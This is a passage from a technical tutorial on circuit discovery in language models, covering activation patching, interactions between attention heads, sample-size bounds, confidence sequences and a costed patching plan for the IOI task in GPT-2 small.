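If either component suffices, each NIE is 0 but patching both has an effect of 1, so xINT is +1. A negative xINT means that patching both has a smaller effect than the sum of the separate effects. In the network with M = 2A, patching both components has an effect of 3, while their separate effects are 3 and 2, so xINT is −2. Redundancy has the opposite sign in a single component's interaction with its bypass, which was −1 when either route sufficed.

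The formula describes the difficulty but doesn't remove it, because it has one interaction term for every subset, or about 67 million terms for a set of 26 heads. Even if only pairs interact, GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads to test.

The interactions are large in the one circuit that researchers know best. On 1,000 IOI prompt pairs, with the corruption that uses three different names, Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched whole groups of heads:

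| Heads patched | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 ± 0.14 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 ± 0.08 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 ± 0.15 |

In 860 of the 1,000 pairs, patching every head lowers the logit difference less than patching the circuit alone. The other 118 heads help the model while the circuit is intact, and patching them then lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is patched, they push the model towards the wrong name, so patching them too raises the logit difference by 1.08. The interaction between the two groups, measured as a drop in logit difference, is therefore −2.52.

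This causes problems for both designs. In a halving search, a large block may have a smaller effect than one of its parts, so a small effect doesn't justify dropping the block. The 118 heads also have a joint effect of 1.44, or only about 0.012 per head, and a search could use many passes splitting them without finding any important head. In a regression, the coefficients of these heads depend on how often the random subsets disable the circuit.

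All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the upstream heads that detect repetition have a negative xINT, between −0.004 and −0.503. These heads work in series, so patching one leaves less for the other to do. The pairs of S-inhibition and negative name mover heads all have a positive xINT, but neither type is a backup for the other. The negative name movers do less harm when the S-inhibition heads are off. L10H7 becomes helpful, with an NIE of +0.27, when the name movers are off. The sign of xINT therefore doesn't show how two heads are related.

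An on-off design also doesn't show how the response varies with the size of the change. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that deleting a component tests only one size, so the result can't distinguish a later component that switches on after the deletion from one that always responds in proportion to its input. The paper instead changes a component's signal by varying amounts, which takes one pass per amount.

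### AND, OR and ADDER gates

If interactions came in only a few types, a researcher could recognise them without testing every combination. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, propose three: the AND and OR gates described earlier, and an ADDER gate, in which each input contributes separately. Noising one edge at a time misses OR edges and denoising misses AND edges, so running both shows which type each edge belongs to:

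- An edge that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate.
- An edge that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate.
- An edge that both find belongs to an ADDER gate.

Searching in both directions only doubles the number of passes. Chen and colleagues tested the AND, OR and ADDER labels by removing one or two edges into the same component of GPT-2 small on IOI. Removing two edges into an AND gate changed the output about as much as removing one. Removing one edge into an OR gate had little effect, and removing two edges into an ADDER gate had a much larger effect than removing one. Removing a circuit found in both directions also damaged the model more than removing one found by noising alone, but the two-way circuit on its own reproduced the model's behaviour no better than the noising circuit did.

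The labels depend on how many edges each search keeps. If noising keeps many more than denoising, some ADDER edges are mislabeled as AND edges. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the same number in both searches, which is an assumption about the network rather than a measurement.

Their argument also assumes that each gate feeds directly into the output, and it can fail when gates are nested. Suppose the output needs A3 and at least one of A1 and A2. Noising A1 has no effect because A2 is still intact, and denoising A1 has no effect because A3 is still corrupted. The same is true of A2, so both sweeps miss both components. Random ablation with p = 0.5 would detect them. A1 changes the output only when A2 is off and A3 is on, which happens in a quarter of the passes, so its coefficient is a quarter of the full effect.

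### What each assumption saves

Regression can also include interactions explicitly. *SPEX* (2025) does this with specially designed on-off patterns, but it needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions of up to five features among 100. *ProxySPEX* (2025) needs about a tenth as many. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues noticed that when several features interact strongly, smaller subsets of them usually have strong effects too. Decision trees are good at learning functions of this kind, so *ProxySPEX* fits an ensemble of trees to the results of random on-off patterns and extracts the interactions from the trees.

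The ProxySPEX paper mainly studies words, sentences and image patches, but it also tests attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, three layers at a time. When most of the heads had to be removed, keeping those selected with ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than keeping those selected with the Lasso. ProxySPEX does less well when many components interact but smaller subsets of them do not.

Bair and colleagues report that their Lasso found maths heads as well as ProxySPEX did, using 300 evaluations instead of 500. They gave ProxySPEX only a tenth of the budget used in the original work, so the comparison doesn't show that interactions can be ignored. However, the Lasso searched all 1,024 heads, while ProxySPEX searched only 96.

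Butler and colleagues use 2 to 8 times n log₂ n runs for n features. The next table applies this rule and the earlier counts to a case with 1,024 components, 4 of which matter.

| Assumption | Design | Patched passes per prompt pair |
|---|---|---|
| Effects add up exactly and never cancel | Halving, with one half of each block found by subtraction | at most 36 |
| No cancellation or redundancy | Halving | at most 71 |
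| Effects roughly add up | Random subsets with Lasso | roughly 100 to 300 |
| None, if single effects are enough | Sweep | 1,024 |
| Every interaction is a gate next to the output | Noising and denoising sweeps | 2,048 |
| Backups appear once a stronger component is off | Greedy search | 4,090 |
| Large interactions come with smaller ones | ProxySPEX | 20,480 to 81,920 |
| Only pairs interact | Every component and every pair | 524,800 |
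| None, with all interactions wanted | Every subset | 2¹⁰²⁴ |

The Lasso figure is the least certain because its number of evaluations comes from Bair and colleagues, who averaged each evaluation over many prompts. The rule for ProxySPEX is a heuristic, and 1,024 components is twice the 512 features in the largest tests of ProxySPEX.

A design can use fewer than 1,024 passes only by assuming that few components matter and that they interact in harmless ways. A design that looks for interactions takes more passes than a sweep. A sweep makes no assumptions about interactions, and it is hard to beat on a small model if a researcher needs only single-component effects.

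### Learning which sets to patch

Another option is to give up on measuring every interaction and search directly for sets with large joint effects. *Slaying the Hydra* does this with an algorithm called JuntaLearner. Its estimand is the witness-integrated set effect (WISE), which for noising is

WISE = average over M and W of [Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'), W(a))]

Here M is a *set* of components that take their corrupted values. W is a set of downstream witnesses, pinned to their clean values as before. If a component and its backup are both in M, the experiment measures their joint effect.

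A researcher can estimate a component's contribution to WISE by comparing random sets of components that include it with random sets that don't, as Kramár and colleagues do when they check rejected components. The sets have to be the same size, because larger sets do more damage regardless of which components they contain. But every component must appear in many sets, so *Slaying the Hydra* uses this method only on its smaller models.

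JuntaLearner instead learns which sets are worth testing. Each head has an adjustable score, initially zero. In each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It takes P prompt pairs and draws B sets of k heads. To draw a set, it adds random noise to every head's score and keeps the k highest.
2. It patches each set, pins any witnesses and measures the average effect. The forward passes are real interventions, with every head fully patched, pinned or left alone.
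3. A backward pass estimates how the average effect would change if each head were more likely to be drawn, and the algorithm adjusts the scores accordingly.

The measured effects are exact, but gradients guide the search, and the backward pass computes them as if the choice of heads were continuous. On Llama-3.1-8B, the sets shrink from 142 heads to 71, 43, 21 and 7. Large sets can reveal effects that appear only when several heads are patched together, and smaller sets help separate the heads within them. Unlike halving, the search never permanently discards a head. The final ranking adds up each head's gradients over the whole run, with limits so that no single step dominates.

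A run of T steps takes T × B × P combined forward and backward passes, regardless of how many heads the model has. If B were 8 and P were 16, a 150-step run would take 19,200 combined passes, about as much compute as 57,600 forward passes. A sweep of 1,024 heads on 100 prompt pairs takes 102,400 forward passes. For GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, the sweep takes 14,400 forward passes, so learning would take more compute than the sweep.

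The measured times fit this pattern. On the slowest task for Llama-3.1-8B, training took 14 to 16 minutes and the exact sweep took 97 minutes. On GPT-2 small and Qwen3-1.7B, training took two to eight times as long as the sweep. These times don't include finding good settings. The study trained 158 configurations on the Llama model, which would take about 40 hours at 15 minutes each. Other researchers can start from the published defaults, but these may not suit a new model.

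*Slaying the Hydra* compares the rankings on five tasks in each of three models. "Kill" measures how much of the behaviour disappears when the top heads are patched, and "faithfulness" measures how much remains when all the other heads are patched. "Net" is kill minus the average damage to other tasks. Each score gives extra weight to small circuits, and the best possible value is 1.

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
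|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, default settings | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact noising sweep | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

With default settings, JuntaLearner is barely better than the exact sweep, which tests one head at a time and ignores interactions between heads. The tuned version does better, but its settings were chosen because they scored highest on each task and measure, which inflates its results. Most of the practical gain is therefore speed on a large model.

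Training with shrinking sets beat training only on single heads, on all three measures and all three models. *Slaying the Hydra* takes this as the clearest sign that sets matter. The result may also just mean that large sets make training easier, since an exact sweep of single heads does almost as well as the full method.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) also learns a ranking, but in the opposite direction, by patching everything outside the circuit. Faithfulness is measured the same way, and on that measure the method does nearly as well as JuntaLearner. In a test on 12 combinations of models and tasks from the MIB benchmark, its circuits often produced a larger logit difference than the full model. JuntaLearner scored 9.1 out of 12 and Matryoshka attribution 1.0 under the circuit-model distance, which penalises such overshooting, but Matryoshka attribution was ahead on a measure that rewards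 it. Kill and net are more useful for finding which heads a behaviour depends on, because a circuit can reproduce a behaviour while the model still has a backup for it elsewhere.

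## Deciding how many prompts to run and when to stop

A patched pass gives an effect for only one prompt pair, so any of these designs has to be repeated on many pairs. The compute required grows in proportion to the number of pairs, n. Zhang and Nanda used 500 prompts, while *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) gave each circuit-finding method 100 prompts per task and random seed. A researcher can instead calculate n from the largest error they are willing to accept.

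### A sample size from Hoeffding's inequality

Suppose each prompt pair gives a score between 0 and 1 and the pairs are independent draws from the population. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average of n scores is more than ε away from the population mean:

P(error > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

If δ is the acceptable chance of a larger error, setting the right side to δ and solving for n gives

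n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Keeping the error to at most 0.05 with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) takes 3.689/0.005, or 738, prompt pairs. Halving that limit to 0.025 takes four times as many, 2,952.

If a sweep produces 144 separate 95% intervals and each misses the true effect 5% of the time, about seven will miss on average. The Bonferroni correction makes all of them hold together with 95% confidence by allowing each interval a failure chance of δ/144, so the chance that any interval misses is at most δ. This raises n to 1,732.

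| Components | Prompt pairs for an error of 0.05 | Patched passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 738 | 738 |
| 144 (heads of GPT-2 small) | 1,732 | 249,408 |
| 307,200 (neurons of GPT-2 XL) | 3,265 | 1.0 billion |
| 2.7 billion (Chinchilla neurons at each position) | 5,082 | 13.7 trillion |

The number of pairs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of components, because the chance of a large error falls exponentially with the number of pairs. Doubling the number of components adds 139 pairs, whether the study starts with 144 components or a billion. But every component needs its own pass on every pair, so the total number of passes grows slightly faster than the number of components.

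Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable scores possible, half of them 0 and half of them 1, which have a standard deviation of 0.5. The usual normal approximation uses the actual standard deviation s and gives n = (1.96 s/ε)². For one component and an error ε of 0.05, n is 385 pairs if s is 0.5 and 62 if s is 0.2. This result is only approximate, and it requires a reasonably large n that the researcher has fixed in advance.

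### Scores without limits

A logit difference has no upper or lower limit, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to it directly. Suppose a patch changes the logit difference by 10,000 on one prompt in 10,000 and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is 1, but a sample of 738 prompts has a 93% chance of containing no such prompt, in which case the estimate is 0.

If the researcher can guarantee that all scores lie in a range of width R, the required n is R² times as large as for a range of width 1. With a range from −5 to 5, keeping the error in logit difference within 0.1 takes 18,445 pairs. That is often far more than necessary. For noising head L9H9, Vaidyanathan and colleagues obtained an interval of ±0.037 from 1,000 pairs. By the normal approximation, about 137 pairs would give ±0.1.

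Asiaee instead uses recovery and clips it, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. He argues that clipping is often acceptable because extreme values can come from unnatural interventions. But clipping also changes the estimand. A component with a recovery of 0.2 on half the prompts and −0.2 on the other half averages 0 before clipping and 0.1 after. A negative name mover would score close to zero and look unimportant. Clipping to the range from −1 to 1 keeps the sign but needs four times as many pairs for the same guarantee.

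### Why early looks invalidate an ordinary interval

Many researchers check their results after 100 prompts, then after 200, and stop once the interval excludes zero. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't account for these repeated checks. Each check is another chance for the interval to exclude zero by luck, and the researcher stops when it does. With ten equally spaced checks of normally distributed data, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 19%, and it approaches 100% as the checks continue indefinitely.

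A researcher who wants only a few looks can plan them and divide δ among them. Five planned looks take 1,060 pairs instead of 738 for an error of 0.05 at the last look. For unlimited looks, the researcher needs a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals C_1, C_2, … that satisfies

P(θ is in C_n for every n) ≥ 1 − δ

where θ is the true mean. Statisticians call such intervals anytime-valid, because they hold at whatever point the researcher stops.

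Asiaee builds his framework, Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF), on confidence sequences. His estimand is

θ = E[Y(X, I)]

where Y is a score between 0 and 1, X is an input from a stated population and I is an intervention from a stated distribution. For a single fixed patch, I is always the same. If the study swaps random sets of activations, the distribution of I says how often it swaps each set.

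The simplest sequence in CIF divides δ among all possible sample sizes, giving δ_n = 6δ/(π²n²) to sample size n. These shares add up to δ, so applying Hoeffding's inequality at each n gives intervals with half-width

b_n = √( ln(2/δ_n) / (2n) )

that all hold together. After 738 pairs the half-width is 0.109 instead of 0.05, and it takes 4,172 pairs to reach 0.05. Unlimited looks therefore cost more than five times as many passes with this method.

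### Confidence sequences from betting

CIF also includes a sequence that narrows faster when the scores vary little. For each candidate mean m, a program starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. After n scores, the capital is

K_n(m) = (1 + λ_1(Y_1 − m)) × … × (1 + λ_n(Y_n − m))

where λ_t is the size and direction of each bet, chosen only from earlier scores. If m is the true mean, the bets are fair, and by a result called Ville's inequality the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The confidence interval therefore contains the values of m for which the capital is below 20.

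Suppose every score is 1 and the researcher wants to show that the mean is above 0.9. Asiaee limits bets to 0.5, so each score multiplies the capital for m = 0.9 by at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05. The capital passes 20 after 62 scores, whereas the Hoeffding-style sequence needs 889 scores.

Asiaee reports that betting cuts the number of tests by 10 to 30 times compared with Hoeffding-style sequences, not with an ordinary analysis. If each score is a pass or a fail and the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance, 29 passes in a row are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the pass rate is above 0.9. In this example, being free to stop at any time roughly doubles the number of tests needed.

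### What the experiments found

Asiaee made simplified versions of a small network that recognises handwritten digits by removing or merging units in a hidden layer, then swapped random activations between images in both the original and the simplified network. Fidelity was the share of tests in which the two networks gave the same answer. When each activation had a 10% chance of being swapped, it took 64 tests with betting, and 1,141 with the Hoeffding-style sequence, to show that a version with half the units had a fidelity above 0.90. When the chance was 50%, the best simplified version had an estimated fidelity of 0.69. An interval computed for one distribution of interventions therefore does not bound the fidelity under another.

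The other main experiment restored sets of heads in GPT-2 small on the IOI task and measured clipped recovery. Asiaee stopped at 2,000 prompt pairs.

| Heads restored | Average recovery | Pairs to show at least 0.90 (betting) | Pairs to show at least 0.90 (Hoeffding-style) | Pairs to show at least 0.95 (betting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | over 2,000 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | over 2,000 | 1,545 |
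| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 1,973 | 413 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 1,875 | 357 |

With only one set of heads to test, the clean and corrupted runs use most of the compute. The 102 pairs in the last row take 204 of these runs and 102 patched runs.

These cases favour betting because scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.97 can't have a standard deviation above 0.17, compared with a maximum of 0.5 for scores that average 0.5. More tests are also needed when fidelity is close to the threshold. One simplified digit network had an estimated fidelity of 0.917, and showing that its fidelity was above 0.90 took 4,725 tests even with betting.

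Asiaee also tested whether the intervals stay valid under early stopping, by checking them after every 10 tests and stopping as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. Over 500 runs, 96.6% of the betting intervals contained the true mean, above the guaranteed 95%. The Hoeffding-style intervals contained it in every run, which is another sign that they are wider than necessary.

### Sampling more often where failures occur

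If a researcher finds a failure and runs more tests like it, the plain average of the results is a biased estimate of the failure rate. Suppose 10% of the tests in the target population are of a rare type that fails 40% of the time, and the others fail 2% of the time. The true failure rate is 5.8%, but if half the tests the researcher runs are of the rare type, the plain average is 21%.

Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each score by the test's probability in the target population divided by its probability in the sample. Here the weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the rare type and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the others, and the weighted average is again 5.8%. CIF draws a fixed share of tests, 1 − α, from the target population and the rest from any distribution the researcher chooses, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). The researcher can change that distribution in response to earlier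 results.

Adaptive sampling can expose failures, but it didn't make the intervals narrow sooner. In one of Asiaee's experiments, showing that a network's fidelity was below 0.70 took a median of 88 tests with ordinary sampling and 118 with a sampler that learned from earlier failures. In another, showing that a fidelity was above 0.90 took a median of 1,217 tests with ordinary sampling and 3,800 with the learning sampler. These medians come from only five runs each, but they give no reason to use adaptive sampling for a routine estimate.

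### Dropping components that are already clear

Most components in a sweep have small effects, and it rarely matters whether such an effect is 0.01 or 0.02. The researcher can stop testing these components early and use the remaining passes on those whose effects are still uncertain.

For example, suppose a researcher wants to find which of 1,000 components have an average recovery above 0.25 and plans looks after 200, 800 and 3,200 pairs. That makes 3,000 intervals, so each gets a failure chance of 0.05/3,000. By Hoeffding's inequality, the half-widths are 0.171, 0.086 and 0.043. After 200 pairs, the researcher can drop every component that averages below 0.079 and accept every one above 0.421. If that settles 900 components and the second look settles 80 of the rest, the study takes

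900 × 200 + 80 × 800 + 20 × 3,200 = 308,000

patched passes, compared with 3.2 million for running every component on all 3,200 pairs.

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applied this idea to image networks. It measured each component's Shapley value, which is the component's average contribution when components are added to the network one at a time in random order. To find the 100 components with the highest values, it used a multi-armed bandit algorithm that keeps a confidence interval for each component's value. The algorithm continues to sample only the components whose interval contains the current 100th-largest estimate, because the others are already clearly in or out of the top 100.

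The intervals come from an empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the variance V of the t scores so far:

half-width = √( 2 ln(2/δ) V / t ) + 7R ln(2/δ) / (3(t − 1))

The second term shrinks much faster than the first, so components with little variation need few samples. On a network with 2,976 components, the algorithm used 8.7% of the samples that uniform sampling needed, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.988 with the one from uniform sampling. But the printed bound covers one component at one sample size, and the algorithm checks thousands of components repeatedly. Guaranteeing the final list would require a smaller δ or anytime-valid intervals.

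Researchers still use this approach. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of rule to find important neurons, and *SHAP@k* (2023) uses bandit methods with error guarantees to find a model's most important input features. Asiaee suggests using confidence sequences to drop weak candidates during circuit discovery, but leaves this to future work.

A researcher with a fixed budget can use sequential halving, which tests all candidate components on a few prompts, drops the worse half, doubles the number of prompts for the rest, and repeats. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (2026) uses a version of it to choose among whole models rather than components. This version keeps only 100 models after the first round and tests all the remaining models on the same queries.

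### Comparing components on the same prompts

Using the same prompts for every candidate makes comparisons more precise. If two components' effects have standard deviations s_1 and s_2 and a correlation r across prompts, the difference between their effects has variance

s_1² + s_2² − 2r s_1 s_2

With separate prompts for each component, the last term is zero. If both standard deviations are 0.6 and r is 0.9, the variance is 0.072 with shared prompts and 0.72 with separate ones. Shared prompts therefore give the same precision with a tenth as many passes. A sweep already runs every component on the same pairs, so the only change needed is to store the result for each pair instead of just the average. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) does this to compare a circuit with the full model prompt by prompt.

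Asiaee compared two simplified digit networks this way, and their fidelities differed by 0.033. The betting interval, with a half-width of 0.016, was narrow enough to show which network had the higher fidelity, but the Hoeffding-style interval, with a half-width of 0.067, was too wide.

Sharing prompts can also reduce precision. If one component matters mainly on the prompts where the other doesn't, r is negative and the variance of the difference increases.

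### Choosing and testing on the same prompts

Suppose all 144 heads in a model have an average effect of zero, but each head's effect has a standard deviation of 0.6 across prompts. After 100 prompts, the standard error of each head's average is 0.06. The largest of the 144 averages will typically be about 0.16 by chance alone. Its ordinary 95% interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.28, so the head looks important. On a fresh set of prompts, its average would probably be close to zero.

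The usual remedy is to choose components on one set of prompts and report their effects on another. Ghorbani and Zou divided 50,000 images into equal halves for this purpose. The second set adds relatively few patched passes because only the chosen components are tested on it. Testing ten components with a joint guarantee and an error of 0.05 takes 1,199 pairs each, or 11,990 patched passes, compared with 249,408 for the same guarantee on all 144 heads. The first set can then be much smaller, though selecting on a small set may miss some important heads.

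*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) tested 144 heads on a copying task with two separate sets of prompts. The head rankings from the two prompt sets had a correlation of 0.974. The five heads that ranked highest on the first prompt set also had a larger average effect on the second than random groups of heads, both with and without matching by layer (p = 0.001 for each comparison, about the lowest possible with 1,000 random groups). The evidence that these heads were specific to copying was less robust.

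The same paper shows an error that testing on new prompts can't reveal. A common method zeroes heads at the wrong point, after the attention layer has mixed their outputs. The effects it measured had almost no correlation (0.057) with those from zeroing the heads before the mixing, and the two methods had none of their top five heads in common.

Some studies add hypotheses as they go, so they can't divide δ among a known number of tests. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses SAFFRON, a procedure that allocates the allowed error across tests as they are added. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. This guarantee is weaker than Bonferroni's, but it makes real effects easier to detect.

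### Averages over different mechanisms

A component that adds 2.0 on one prompt in ten and nothing on the rest has the same average effect, 0.2, as a component that adds 0.2 on every prompt. Running more prompts makes both averages more precise, but the averages still don't distinguish the two components. If a component adds 0.5 on half the prompts and subtracts 0.5 on the others, its average is zero, and a rule that drops components with small averages will discard it.

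Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that whole circuits can hide such mixtures. They found circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for addition and for entity binding (remembering which object is in which box), and measured each circuit's faithfulness, here the share of the model's logit difference that the circuit preserves.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
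|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

High faithfulness doesn't show that the prompts share a mechanism. The circuit found from mixed addition and entity-binding prompts looks as faithful as the circuits found for each task separately, but only 28% of its edges are in both separate circuits. Another 15% are only in the addition circuit, and 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit.

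Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts before averaging. Their method computes gradient scores for every edge on each prompt, clusters prompts with similar scores, and finds a circuit for each cluster. It separated different tasks cleanly, but the results were weaker within single tasks. There, it worked best on seven pairs of prompt variants for which neither variant's circuit worked on the other. For each of these pairs, it put most prompts from the two variants into separate clusters, and in four of the seven pairs the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants. On the remaining pairs, its circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups. The researchers also specified how many groups to look for within a task, a number that researchers in another study might not know.

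For single components, a researcher can start more simply by plotting the effects on individual prompts, which takes no further passes. Two separate peaks, or a few large values among many zeros, suggest that the effect differs between prompts in a way an average doesn't show.

### Carrying a result over to other prompts

A sample-size formula covers only the population that the prompts came from. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks by changing things like the wording or the number of people mentioned, then tested whether each circuit worked on related variants. Across three models, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. In another 86 pairs, one circuit worked on both variants but the other didn't. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's circuit for prompts about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts and 0.27 on prompts about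 the eighth. Rai and colleagues used 600 prompts to find each circuit, but more prompts about the first object would not have revealed this drop.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, likewise report that prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits. Méloux and colleagues seem to find the opposite. Their circuits overlapped by 80% on average when they paraphrased the prompts, compared with 56% when they resampled them. The comparison isn't quite fair because they paraphrased prompts for only two of their three tasks. Resampling also repeats some prompts and omits about a third, so each new dataset contains less information.

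For a claim about a task in general, the number of templates can matter more than the number of prompts. If a dataset has m prompts from each template and effects within a template have a correlation of r, n prompts are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. Suppose r is 0.2. A thousand prompts from 10 templates are then worth about 48 independent prompts, and no number of further prompts from the same 10 templates can raise this above 50. A thousand prompts from 100 templates are worth about 357 and take the same number of patched passes.

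## A costed plan for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small

On the IOI task, GPT-2 small should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

Suppose a hypothetical research group wants to know which of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads this answer depends on. We calculate the pass counts ourselves and take the effect sizes from published measurements of the same heads, so we can see where the plan would go wrong.

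### The question and the tolerated error

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated their prompts from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects. The group uses the same templates and asks:

> For each prompt from these templates, we replace one head's output at all positions with its output on a prompt with the same template and three unrelated names, then recompute all later components. How far does the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name fall on average?

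This is noising, which is suited to testing what the model depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend changing all the names when looking for every relevant component.

Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 on clean prompts. The group accepts an error of 5% of that, or about 0.18, and plans for 738 prompt pairs, the number Hoeffding's inequality gives for an error of 0.05 on scores between 0 and 1. That guarantee doesn't cover logit differences, so the group has to check their actual spread. Among the 26 heads of the known circuit, L8H6 has the widest noising interval in the measurements of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, ±0.060 from 1,000 pairs. With 738 pairs, the normal approximation gives ±0.07 for that head alone and ±0.13 if the intervals for all 144 heads must hold at once, both within the accepted error of 0.18.

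The claim should be limited to these 15 templates. If effects within a template have a correlation of 0.2, the 738 prompts provide only about as much evidence about new templates as 69 independent prompts would.

### The budget

| Item | Calculation | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Stored clean and corrupted runs | 2 × 738 | 1,476 |
| Full sweep | 144 × 738 | 106,272 |
| Gradient screen, backward pass counted as one | 3 × 738 | 2,214 |
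| Gradient screen, backward pass counted as two | 4 × 738 | 2,952 |
| Confirming 20 heads | 20 × 738 | 14,760 |
| All pairs among the 20 heads | 190 × 738 | 140,220 |
| All pairs among the 144 heads | 10,296 × 738 | 7,598,448 |

The screen's two forward passes are the stored runs, so the group runs them only once. Screening all heads and confirming 20 takes 2,214 + 14,760 = 16,974 passes, about one sixth as many as the sweep.

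That figure is slightly too low, because a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes and the confirmation needs fresh prompts, with their own clean and corrupted runs. The group should also check the 124 heads it rejected, in this plan by patching each one on 100 pairs.

| Route | Passes | Share of the full sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Full sweep with stored runs | 107,748 | 100% |
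| Screen and 20 confirmations, backward pass counted as one | 16,974 | 16% |
| The same, backward pass counted as two | 17,712 | 16% |
| The same, with fresh prompts for the confirmation | 19,188 | 18% |
| The same, with 100 pairs for each rejected head | 31,588 | 29% |

So the saving is closer to a factor of three than a factor of six.

All of these counts are for patching a head at every token position at once. Nanda suggests doing this first, then patching only the important heads one position at a time. For 20 heads and a 15-token prompt, this second step takes 221,400 passes with all 738 pairs, about twice as many as the sweep, but 30,000 with 100 pairs.

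### The order of decisions

| Decision | Passes | Sign that the cheap route is failing | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model do the task? | 738, part of the stored runs | Accuracy is well below published figures | Fix the prompts before patching |
| Is one direction enough? | 2,880 | Noising and denoising disagree about the leading heads | Measure both |
| Where does the shortlist end? | 2,952, then 738 per head | The last heads on the list still have effects above 0.18 | Continue down the ranking |
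| Can the other heads be left out? | 12,400 | A rejected head turns out to matter | Lengthen the list or run the sweep |
| Are single effects enough? | 738 per group of heads | A group's effect differs from the sum of its members' effects | Test smaller groups and pairs |

**Clean runs.** Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the repeated one on 99.3% of prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The two figures probably count different things, since "Mary" can have a higher logit than "John" but a lower one than a word like "the". The group has to decide beforehand whether to study all prompts or only those the model gets right, because this changes the population. At 79.7% accuracy, collecting 738 solved prompts would take about 926 draws, which adds 188 clean runs.

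A pilot on ten pairs, with every head patched by both noising and denoising, is enough to reveal a large disagreement between the two directions. For L9H9, the gap of 2.28 would have a standard error of about 0.34, so the group would learn from the pilot that noising alone understates the name movers' effects.

If the group also wants to know which heads can restore the answer, it needs to run both directions throughout. The screen then takes a second backward pass, and the two directions may produce different lists of 20 heads to confirm. With fresh prompts, the total is at most 35,424 passes, still about one sixth of the passes that a sweep in both directions takes.

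**Shortlist.** On almost the same task, Nanda found that gradient scores approximated the effects of real patches well for head outputs, but poorly for the residual stream and the first MLP layer. His two prompts differed only in which name was repeated, so the approximation may be worse when all the names change. The gradient scores also flagged backup heads whose real effects largely cancelled out over the full patch. Testing each such head takes the group 738 passes, but may identify one worth testing again with the name movers off.

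A list of 20 heads is probably too short. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found at least 18 heads that change the logit difference by more than 0.18 when noised, and a list of 20 would contain them all only if the screen ranked them almost perfectly. With a list of 40, the screen and a confirmation on fresh prompts take 33,948 passes. Checking the remaining 104 heads on 100 pairs each brings the total to 44,348 passes, or 41% of the sweep.

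Checking the rejected heads on 100 pairs each would catch the previous-token head L4H11, which attribution patching ranked only 27th. The check would measure its noising effect of 0.451 to within about 0.07.

Patching every rejected head on a few prompts works better here than patching a few heads on every prompt. Patching a random 30 of the 124 rejected heads on 738 pairs each would take 22,140 passes. Even if none of those 30 mattered, up to ten of the other 94 could still be important, at 95% confidence. With millions of neurons, the group would have to sample. Kramár and colleagues consider checking the rejected components optional when missing a few does little harm, but a claim to have found all the important heads requires it.

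**Groups of heads.** The noising effects of the 26 circuit heads add up to 5.66, but patching all 26 together lowers the logit difference by only 4.75, so adding up single effects can be misleading. The gap of 0.91 also greatly understates the interactions, because positive and negative ones largely cancel. The interactions sum to about −3.49 over the 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that detects repetition, and to about +2.62 over the eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover. A group of 20 heads could therefore have many interactions even if its joint effect matched the sum of its single effects, so it makes sense to test smaller groups as well.

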